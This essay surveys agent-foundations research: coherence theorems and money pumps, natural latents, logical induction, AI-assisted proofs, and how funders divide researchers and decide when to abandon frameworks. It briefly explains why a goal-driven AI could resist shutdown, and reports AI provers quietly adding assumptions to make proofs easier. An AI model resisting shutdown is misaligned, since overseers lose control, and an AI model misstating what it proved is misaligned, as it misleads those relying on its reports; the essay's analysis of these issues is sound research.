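A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it wanted each trade. For example, suppose an agent violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has A again and is $3 poorer. An agent that looks ahead might refuse the first swap, so philosophers have also designed pumps for agents that know every offer in advance.

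AI safety researchers used such examples in an argument about advanced AI:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

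People usually add that such systems will pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Most critics attacked the second premise or the added conclusions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), attacked the first premise by looking up the theorems that people had cited for it:

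| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What the first premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage | Which preferences we can represent with expected utility | A link between violating the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that violate the rules of probability expose an agent to sure losses | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

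Money-pump arguments might supply what is missing. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money-pump argument for each axiom. But these arguments need further assumptions about how agents behave. His arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so his case for all four depends on his argument for completeness.

Thornley argues that completeness is a substantive assumption because it allows only one of two ways to have no preference between two things. It allows indifference, as when someone has no preference between two pots of ten dollars but will prefer either pot once it contains an eleventh. It rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. An agent with a preferential gap will still choose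 something if it has to, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

In the money pump for completeness, an agent has A and prefers it to a slightly worse version, A−. It has a preferential gap between B and each of these, so it may swap A for B, then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it had.

The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would refuse to swap B for A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

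In other cases, the policy doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent knows the possible trades in advance and can plan backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, has given up A, and must now choose between B and C. The policy excludes B, even though the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so it would have kept A if it had foreseen this choice. If an agent lacks the advance knowledge or the ability to plan, its losses may come from ignorance or poor planning, and they don't show that its preferences are defective.

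### Replies to the objection

Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. In a looser sense, a coherence theorem shows that if an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view it as having some corresponding kind of consistency. The complete class theorem and the Dutch book arguments qualify. This is a reasonable use of the term, but it doesn't support the first premise, which requires a particular kind of consistency that includes completeness.

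In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell published "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem", a post collected in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*. A theorem about a toy setting can show that coherence results are possible, but applying it to advanced AI would also require showing that real systems meet its premises.

A more worrying reply is that agents with incomplete preferences may avoid sure losses but still miss sure gains. Suppose Alice and Bob act as a group that accepts a deal only if neither loses. Someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and the group refuses. Someone then offers a deal in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and the group refuses again. If the group had accepted both deals, Alice and Bob would each be $2 richer.

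Wentworth once argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because markets pass up sure gains. Another alignment researcher devised the Alice and Bob example to test this claim, and objected that a capable pair wouldn't pass up such gains. Bob could give Alice $2 of his $3, so that each gains $1 from the first deal alone. Or they could agree, before knowing whom the deals would favour, to accept any deal with a positive total gain. Wentworth seemed to accept the point.

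Once Alice and Bob have such an agreement, the group acts as if it had complete preferences over total dollars. This gives capable agents a reason to complete their preferences even if no money pump forces them to. But the example depends on both people valuing money and being able to share it. An agent torn between an egg and a wedding album may have nothing comparable, so the argument covers only some preferential gaps.

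Researchers could look for preferential gaps in actual AI systems. If a language model chooses each of two tasks about half the time, an experimenter can add a small advantage to one and see whether the model reliably picks it. The experimenter would also have to offer the improved task against its original version, to check that the model notices the advantage. Such a test would be much more informative about whether completeness holds for a given system than another money-pump argument.

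### What the model revealed and what it built in

The expected-utility model helped researchers find important problems. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to deliver parcels, and it expects to deliver 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Any plan that makes shutdown less likely will increase its expected deliveries, so the system has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. Most other goals would give it a similar reason.

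This conclusion requires only a system that plans ahead and prefers more deliveries to fewer. Like Carnot's limit on engines, it doesn't depend on every assumption that people used to reach it, so a reader who rejects completeness can still take the problem seriously.

Other features may come from the model. An agent with complete preferences either prefers to keep running, prefers to be off, or is exactly indifferent, and even a tiny bonus for either option breaks exact indifference. If we assume all agents are like this, we will conclude that it is very hard to build one that leaves its off switch alone. An agent with a preferential gap between running and being off could ignore small bonuses for either option. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to train such an agent, but assuming completeness rules it out from the start. The usual arguments also assume that preferences stay the same over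 time and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation, but human preferences often change and often depend on past events.

The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. The agent that paid 3 to get A back loses nothing if the outcomes include the swaps themselves and it values each swap at more than 1. A rock also maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to lying where it is and 0 to everything else. Without some restriction on outcomes, we can represent any behaviour this way, so the representation doesn't imply that a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

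Rohin Shah made this objection in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior". In her reply, listed in AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*, Katja Grace claims only that coherence arguments imply a force towards such behaviour. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and people could test it. They would have to decide in advance which outcomes matter, such as money or completed tasks, then measure whether more capable systems waste less of them.

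### Concepts that different minds share

Wentworth's research on natural abstractions starts from a different problem. People care about things like families and trees, but an AI system might describe the world in different terms. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds will converge on the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes these concepts as relatively short summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. If the hypothesis is true, it should be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system and to tell the system what people want.

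A gas provides some support for the idea. Suppose somebody wants to predict the velocity of one molecule after a long time. Without following every collision exactly, the best anyone can do is use the average energy of the gas to calculate how probable each velocity is. A much more intelligent being would need the same average and couldn't predict better without simulating the whole gas. It is much less clear that trees and families resemble energy in this respect.

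Wentworth hoped that this research would also help explain agency, the subject of his interview in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the programme has the equivalent of one to ten people working full time.

### The two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the programme's clearest mathematics so far. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call it natural over some set of observed parts if it meets two conditions:

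- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent variable, the parts are independent, so learning about one part tells us nothing more about the others.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent variable from any one of the parts.

For instance, suppose somebody flips a coin, puts a red card in each of two envelopes if it lands heads, and puts a blue card in each if it lands tails. They also write a random digit on each card, choosing the two digits separately. Three possible summaries compare as follows:

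| Summary | Makes the envelopes independent | Readable from either envelope |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the cards | Yes | Yes |
| Everything in the first envelope | Yes | No |
| An empty summary | No | Yes |

Only the colour is natural. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any region gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motion in one region gives us almost no information about the motion in another.

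The main theorem is about two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the envelopes but may explain them with different variables. Both explanations must make the envelopes independent. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof for the exact case assumes that Alice uses the colour and fixes a value of Bob's variable. Given that value, the envelopes are independent, so the two cards' colours are independent too. But the colours always match, and independent colours can always match only if neither can vary. Bob's variable therefore determines the colour.

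In the other direction, Bob's variable could be the full contents of either envelope, since the envelopes are independent given either one. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if we can read it from each envelope.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for variables that only approximately meet the conditions. In their example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. If most of the first flips were heads, most of the second probably will be too. Someone who has seen the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

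Natural latents don't always exist, even approximately. Suppose the two cards have no digits, and their colours match only three times in four. An empty summary leaves 0.19 bits of shared information unexplained. Using the first card's colour as the summary explains all of it, but someone who has seen only the second card is uncertain about that colour by 0.81 bits. No summary meets both conditions exactly.

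### Criticism of the programme

In 2023, three alignment researchers published a long review of Wentworth's earlier work. They thought abstractions were an important subject and were glad somebody was working on them, but they found large gaps between the theorems and the programme's main claims.

- The theorems described what happens in infinitely large systems or at infinite distances. A gear's rotation is useful to someone standing next to it, but noise has erased it long before it reaches another galaxy.
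- The definitions depended on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position then reveals the side. If we describe the same pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, only the centre reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears.
- The theorems ignored how minds encode information. If one mind's concept is a scrambled version of another's, each may determine the other although no feasible computation can translate between them.
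- Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had run any major experiments.

Wentworth agreed with the first and third points and said he was working on both. He rejected the second, arguing that physical effects act locally and that this strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. The reviewers doubted that this was enough, since physicists often describe a system by its centre of mass. On the last point, Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that read digits, and said he ran experiments only to find out which theory was right. He also defended his informal style, saying researchers shouldn't add formal detail until they know which formalism is right.

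Another researcher reviewed the work in the same year. He had independently hoped for such a theory of abstractions, and he questioned Wentworth about it for much of a 36-hour journey. He found that one central theorem needed infinitely many variables, and he couldn't come up with a version that worked for a finite number. He objected that such a theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. He thought somebody could probably repair the theorem, and said he would welcome that.

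The 2025 paper answers this complaint rather well, since its theorem needs only two observed parts and has explicit error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell now treat the choice of variables as a premise, assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe. The encoding problem remains, because although a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, computing it could be as hard as breaking a code. Interpretability researchers had the same difficulty with mappings complicated enough to match any network to any algorithm.

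The definition also has trouble with some ordinary concepts. One reader asked how it would handle the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor are three objects, but nobody can tell that from the rug alone. Perhaps "three" becomes redundant across many groups of three things, or perhaps mathematical concepts need a separate theory. Cases like this are a good way to test a definition without equipment.

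Sam Eisenstat has since developed a rival theory of concepts called condensation. *Condensation*, a 2025 introduction by Abram Demski, says the theory's goals and methods resemble Wentworth's. Researchers have begun to compare the two theories mathematically. The most useful result would be a dataset on which they pick out different concepts, because researchers could then check which concepts people or trained networks actually use.

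### Logical induction

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed a definition differently. They started with a list of requirements, most of them proposed by other people and some decades old, and looked for one principle that would satisfy as many as possible.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly rational reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Yet it is reasonable for people who haven't calculated the digit to be unsure of it.

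Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if true and nothing if false. A probability of 0.4 means traders can buy or sell that share for 40 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Many of the other requirements follow from this one. For example, suppose the price of a share kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The requirement forbids this, so the reasoner must eventually settle on a probability for each statement. Or suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for later and later digits. A trader who sold them would have to pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, making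 an average of 20 cents per share. The reasoner must therefore learn to give such statements a probability of about 10%, if no efficient method predicts the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 requirements. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and then proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the definition captures something about reasoning. It's weaker than Shannon's argument for entropy, though, because many different logical inductors satisfy the definition, and what it requires depends on which traders are allowed.

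The remaining five requirements show what the definition leaves out. One is the fourth requirement in the impossibility result above, which no algorithm can meet together with the others in that result. The algorithm also isn't efficient and can't choose which questions to spend time on. It is unclear whether it meets the last two, which concern reasoning from false assumptions and using old evidence for new theories.

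The algorithm is far too slow to use. On each day it combines a growing number of traders into one firm, then searches for prices at which that firm makes almost no money. Most of its good properties appear only after an unspecified time, and a better algorithm couldn't fully fix this. If somebody could calculate how long to wait until the price of any provable statement stays within a given distance of $1, they could use the prices to work out whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer program can do in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

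As a definition, logical induction is stronger than natural latents were in 2023, but it isn't a method an engineer could use. Anyone who applies it to a real AI system needs a separate argument that a system with limited time would behave similarly.

### Is theorem-led work worth doing?

About a decade before large language models succeeded, much of AI safety was this kind of mathematics. Davidmanheim (2023), in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, once its best-known advocate, has since said there is too little time left for it to have a significant effect. Davidmanheim thinks this conclusion is premature because foundational research can clear up confusions and inform work on systems built with present methods, even if it doesn't directly make any system safe within a few years. He adds that people who are good at this mathematics may not be equally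 good at machine learning experiments, so stopping it wouldn't simply move their effort elsewhere.

The argument about people seems right for at least some of them. The argument about usefulness needs examples, and a commenter found the ones given unconvincing. Interpretability, for instance, uses mathematics but is mostly machine learning research.

Other defenders want not only clarity but also proofs that an AI system is safe, because a proof could still apply when the system becomes more capable or encounters untested conditions. But a proof covers only systems that meet its premises. One critic imagines a team that proves its training method produces a safe system, using equations that treat training as continuous. Real training moves in discrete steps, and in this scenario a step at a critical point takes the network in a direction the equations ruled out. Deep learning theorists have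 found a similar difference in real networks, which settle where the curvature of the loss depends on the step size.

Another critic sees very little chance of success for a plan that relies on AI systems fully meeting specifications that everyone accepts. The critic warns that teams focused on proofs may lose to teams focused on what users want, and cites the digital currency system Ethereum. Its developers moved fast, and hacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival system built around formal proofs still hasn't overtaken it, though the critic concedes that Ethereum had the advantage of being first. The critic was not convinced by the historical argument that practice tends to come before theory, as gambling came thousands of years before probability theory, and noted that the theory of computation preceded modern computers.

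Defenders reply that theorists should start from weak premises, test each theorem on real systems and only then build on it. Much of agent foundations hasn't followed this good advice yet. None of the three frameworks here began with measurements on AI systems, and reviewers of the natural abstraction programme complained about how little testing had been done.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems proved many long-open conjectures in 2026. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post from that year, describes amateurs getting major results just by asking a model for them, and senior researchers leaving for AI companies. Agent foundations depends heavily on proofs, so AI provers could change it more than they change most fields.

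It has already affected research on natural latents. Besides the version above, Wentworth and Lorell had used a looser one called a stochastic natural latent. In one reader's example, temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Once we have seen either the mirror or the skin, looking at the other tells us almost nothing more about the temperature. But neither reveals the exact temperature, so temperature doesn't meet the redundancy condition. A coarser variable might meet it, such as whether the temperature is in the range at which mirrors fog up.

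Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, in general, wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate one of the stricter, deterministic kind exists too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof. In August they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and said they expected it to be foundational for nearly all their later work on the subject. Two other researchers then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this result.

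In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI systems, Lorell had a new proof that the errors of the stricter latent add up to at most 1,771 times those of the looser one. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the looser latent's errors total 0.001 bits, this guarantees only that the stricter latent's errors total at most about 1.77 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no variable. Other people soon used AI systems to reduce the factor to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound in the same example to 0.096 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the best possible factor is about 2.

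Lorell didn't want to write the proof out in words because it was too complicated. One reader wondered whether this meant that an intermediate theory was missing or that the conjecture was unnatural. Another thought that a proof with a factor of 500 probably relies on irrelevant tricks, and that one with a factor near the true value would reveal much more about the problem's structure. The proof therefore settled whether the conjecture was true but gave people little insight into why.

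People also had to make sure that the computer had checked the right statement. One researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and showed that the proof covered that version too. The same researcher had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. Another researcher used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observed parts, then noticed that the proof was about a weaker kind of redundancy than intended. In the weaker kind, we can work out the latent variable with any one part left out, while in the intended kind we can work it out from each part alone. Lean couldn't have caught this because it checks whether a proof establishes the written statement, and the mistake was in the statement.

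These episodes suggest that, at least in this small field, good definitions and theorem statements are now scarcer than proofs. AI systems can also help with definitions. When somebody proposed a stronger version of Lorell's theorem, a reader's AI system produced a counterexample within the discussion, and the proposer accepted it. Researchers could ask for such counterexamples, which used to take a person weeks each, before they adopt a definition. AI systems may also become good at proposing definitions, but the work on natural latents includes no clear example yet.

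When proofs take little effort to produce, it is harder to judge a framework by its theorems. A difficult proof used to show at least that capable people had thought a statement was worth months of their time. Now a supporter can produce dozens of correct theorems about a definition that fits nothing. The researcher who extended the result to more parts had used a great deal of computing on the problem, but did not think it was especially important for natural abstractions. Before starting work on a conjecture, supporters could write down what they would do differently if it were false.

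## Deciding how much effort a framework gets and when to leave it

After running all these checks, a funder or a researcher choosing a topic may find that two frameworks are promising and that one looks somewhat better. If everybody backs that one, nobody will find out whether the other would have worked. How much effort a framework deserves therefore depends partly on how many people already work on it.

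### Dividing a hundred researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem using the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Suppose that one morning in 1787 the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If all chemists had worked on the more probable theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result. Each choice would have been reasonable, but together the chemists would have neglected a theory that was almost as likely to be true.

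To see how much a division of labour can help, suppose that 100 researchers can work on framework A or framework B. With n people working on it, each succeeds with a probability of

A: 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.4(1 − e^(−n/20)).

We can read 0.8 and 0.4 as the chances that each framework can succeed at all. The part in brackets is then the chance that n people make it succeed within, say, ten years, provided that it can. Each additional person helps less than the one before. If the two frameworks' chances are independent, the results are:

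| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

Moving 30 people from A to B lowers A's chance by less than two percentage points and gives B a 31% chance. Even an equal split does better than putting everyone on A.

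Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two approaches can succeed. This makes dividing the work more valuable, because B can then succeed only when A fails. If we replace 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.6 and 0.3, putting everyone on the better approach gives a 60% chance of success. The best split, 57 to 43, gives 83%.

In a small field, dividing researchers between approaches can be a mistake. By Kitcher's formula, with the same curves, everyone should work on the better approach if there are fewer than about 14 researchers. Some programmes in agent foundations are smaller than that. Nobody can measure such curves precisely, but people who know a field can often judge whether one more person would make much difference to its main framework.

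### Why researchers crowd onto one framework

If researchers consider only which framework is better, they will all choose A. A researcher working alone would have a 3.9% chance of success with A and a 2.0% chance with B.

Kitcher argued that ambition can correct this. Suppose that each framework's success earns one prize, and that everyone working on that framework has an equal chance of winning it. If all 100 people work on A, each has a 0.8% chance of winning, while the first person to move to B would have a 2.0% chance. Others would follow until about 72 people worked on A and 28 on B, which is close to the best split.

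This no longer works if a framework needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considered an S-shaped curve, on which the first few researchers achieve almost nothing. If a framework needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, the first person to move to B has only a 0.13% chance of a prize, so nobody leaves A. If a laboratory of ten moves together, each member has a chance of about 1.0%, which is better than staying. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory directors who can move a whole group. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this kind of group move when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

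Researchers also need jobs, students and reviewers, which are usually easier to find if they use the more popular framework. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions also affect how researchers divide themselves among approaches, so funders can't rely on individual ambition alone. If a neglected framework needs a critical mass of researchers, a grant for one group will probably do more good than the same money spread across isolated individuals.

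### Would it help to share fewer results?

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a group can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. We can picture his simulations as doctors choosing between two drugs. The old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then learns from their own results and those of certain colleagues.

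If all the doctors see all the results, an unlucky run can lead everybody to drop the new drug. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage becomes clear. Doctors in a ring choose correctly more often, but take longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with other settings. With six doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points. At 53% it practically disappeared. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the ring always chose correctly and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

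Sharing less therefore helps only when a few researchers with little data are comparing nearly equal options. A young field may well be in that position, but its researchers can't easily tell, because they are still trying to find out how much the options differ. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that adding researchers or data could improve accuracy just as much without such a long delay.

The best-known historical example has become less convincing too. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria now known to cause most ulcers. Philosophers have blamed his influential study for a delay of about thirty years. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's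 study and found that hardly anyone was working on the bacterial hypothesis. They add that other examples may be hard to find, since a widely read mistake also gets more critical attention.

A more robust result is that groups do better if their members don't agree too soon. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging a temporary variety of solutions. Stubborn researchers, for instance, can have this effect. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Funding a rival group and letting everybody share results seems much safer than restricting communication.

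### Chang's case for keeping several systems

In these models, variety is useful because it helps researchers eventually agree on the right answer. The philosopher Hasok Chang defends a more permanent kind of variety in *Is Water H2O?* (2012). He argues that scientists should maintain several systems of practice, each with its own concepts, methods and aims, even after one becomes dominant. Nobody can predict which system will succeed, and one system may answer questions that another handles badly. For example, phlogiston theorists explained why metals resemble each other by saying that they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no comparable explanation, and Chang thinks chemists gave up phlogiston too early.

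People can also combine frameworks. Satellite navigation uses Newtonian mechanics for the satellites' orbits, quantum mechanics for their atomic clocks, and relativity to correct those clocks. This is a good argument against insisting on one framework for every purpose. It gives much weaker support to keeping two speculative frameworks when neither has solved a problem yet, because engineers already know where each of the theories used in satellite navigation works.

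### Shannon and the bandwagon

Claude Shannon saw researchers rush to adopt information theory, the framework he had invented. In 1953 *Fortune* introduced the theory to the public and compared it with relativity and quantum theory. According to *TMI*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, he had read a draft of the article and asked for a more modest opening. Researchers were soon applying the theory to subjects as distant as birdsong, and mentioning it often helped them get funding.

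In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' information theory group asked whether it should expand into fields such as management, biology and psychology. Shannon answered with an editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956). He warned that the theory was no cure-all even for communication engineers, and that the excitement could collapse overnight. "Seldom do more than a few of nature's secrets give way at one time," he wrote. He expected some of the concepts to be useful in other fields, but only after "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". He also asked his colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

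John Pierce, an engineer who wrote a popular introduction to information theory, was harsher. Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016) quotes him as saying in 1961 that much of the work in psychology had merely attached new terms to old, vague ideas. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), Pierce wrote that most papers published on information theory through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

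Some uses in psychology did last. In 1952 William Hick found that people's reaction time increases by roughly the same amount each time the number of equally likely signals doubles, as expected if the delay depends on the number of bits. Designers of computer interfaces still use this result. But *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* reports that applications in psychology declined within a couple of decades, partly because psychologists had trouble measuring how uncertain people feel.

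Research on memory shows why each application needed its own test. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat about nine binary digits or about five short words. A word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. People therefore remember about 9 bits in one case and about 50 in the other, so the limit isn't a fixed number of bits.

Information theory had more lasting success in machine learning. For example, engineers train language models to minimise cross-entropy, which measures how many bits a model would need, on average, to encode the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, that word takes 3 bits to encode. Cross-entropy directly measures the quality of the model's predictions, which is what the engineers want to improve, whereas people who borrowed only the word "information" had no quantity tied to their goals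 in this way.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging research programmes by how they change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme has a hard core of claims its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions they may change. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, for instance, astronomers could look for another body pulling on it without giving up Newton's laws.

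A programme is progressive if such changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if its members adjust their assumptions only to accommodate failures, or if the new predictions keep failing. Physicists who chose a new shape for vortex atoms after each setback fit this description. Lakatos later also gave a programme credit for explaining known facts that nobody had used to build it, as Einstein's theory did with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

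Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he thought scientists could reasonably keep working on one that faced an unsolved problem. For example, Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth moves round the Sun, which implies that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers didn't detect this shift until 1838, when they had good enough telescopes.

In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, and that any limit can be met with the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists or funders what to do. Feyerabend thought that standards that never require anyone to stop are hardly different from no standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,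 his objection is still unanswered.

A funder can't wait for philosophers to settle when to abandon a framework, but faces an easier question than Lakatos did. The funder can move most of the money elsewhere without showing that the framework is false, and a few people can continue working on it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up.

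The earlier example also gives a rough idea of how much a failure should count. Suppose that 70 people work on A and 30 on B for ten years, and neither group succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A can succeed at all falls from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.03)/(0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2) ≈ 0.11,

where 0.03 is the chance that 70 people would have failed even if A could succeed. For B, the chance falls only from 0.4 to 0.13, because fewer people tried. B is now the slightly better bet, although it started out much worse.

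A's supporters may say that ten years was never enough. If even a workable framework had only a 10% chance of succeeding by then, the failure lowers the probability that A is workable only from 0.8 to 0.78. That may be a fair answer, but they should have given the 10% figure when they asked for the money, because it would also have made the grant less attractive. Supporters therefore have to say how likely success is within any period they ask for, although this doesn't give Feyerabend a universal time limit.

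### String theory

String theory is a difficult case for any such rule. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its supporters hope it will unify gravity with the other forces. Physicists first developed it around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Their equations kept producing an unwanted massless particle that nobody had put in, and in 1974 they realised that it had the properties expected of a particle that carries gravity. But the strings would probably be so small that seeing them directly would take a collider with about 10¹⁵ times the energy of today's largest, and no experiment has confirmed a prediction that distinguishes string theory from its rivals.

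By Lakatos's original definition, a programme without confirmed new predictions is degenerating, however much mathematics it produces. Richard Dawid, a philosopher trained in physics, argues in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can still have reasons to trust the theory. He gives three:

- Physicists have looked hard for other ways to unify the forces and haven't found one as good.
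- Earlier theories in particle physics that seemed to have no alternatives later passed experimental tests. Physicists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, for example, and found it in 2012.
- String theory has solved problems that it wasn't designed to solve. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to calculate the entropy of certain idealised black holes, and their answer matched a formula that physicists had derived in another way.

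Dawid doesn't claim that this kind of support is as strong as a successful experiment. Lee Smolin, in *The Trouble with Physics*, and Peter Woit, in *Not Even Wrong*, had already raised objections in 2006 that apply to his arguments. Both complained that string theory dominated its field without making testable predictions. Smolin had worked on a rival called loop quantum gravity, so he didn't accept that there were no alternatives. He also argued that a programme shouldn't dominate a field's institutions before it has convincing evidence.

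This dominance weakens Dawid's first argument because the more a field crowds onto one framework, the less its failure to find another suggests that none exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no good alternative exists, and that in that case a search would find nothing 90% of the time. If physicists search thoroughly and would miss an existing alternative 30% of the time, an unsuccessful search raises the 30% to 56%. If hardly anyone has looked, so that they would miss one 80% of the time, it rises only to 33%.

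The argument from past successes depends on which theories we count. Physicists also found the simplest grand unified theory of 1974 attractive, but it predicted a rate of proton decay that experiments in the 1980s ruled out. The black hole calculation is impressive because it could have given a different answer. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so the match shows only that two pieces of theory agree, not that either describes nature.

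Woit and Smolin also stress how many solutions string theory has. A common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰, and particles and forces differ from one solution to another. Unless theorists find a way to choose among the solutions, they may be able to fit the theory to almost anything a collider finds.

Dawid's arguments justify continuing some research on string theory, especially since experiments at the necessary energies may be impossible for a very long time. They don't justify giving it any particular share of the field's jobs. If experiments can't decide between the approaches soon, that is another reason to keep several of them going.

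### Writing down when to stop

Supporters and funders are more likely to recognise a failure if they have agreed beforehand what it would look like. They need to write down four things before the money is spent. This example is for a grant to improve dictionaries of a language model's features:

| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The expected result | On three tasks chosen by outsiders, detectors built from the dictionary make at least 20% fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs than the rival |
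| The date | 1 July 2028 |
| The rival | The best simple probe, with the same budget for improving it |
| What would make the funder stop | The dictionary misses the target on two or more tasks |

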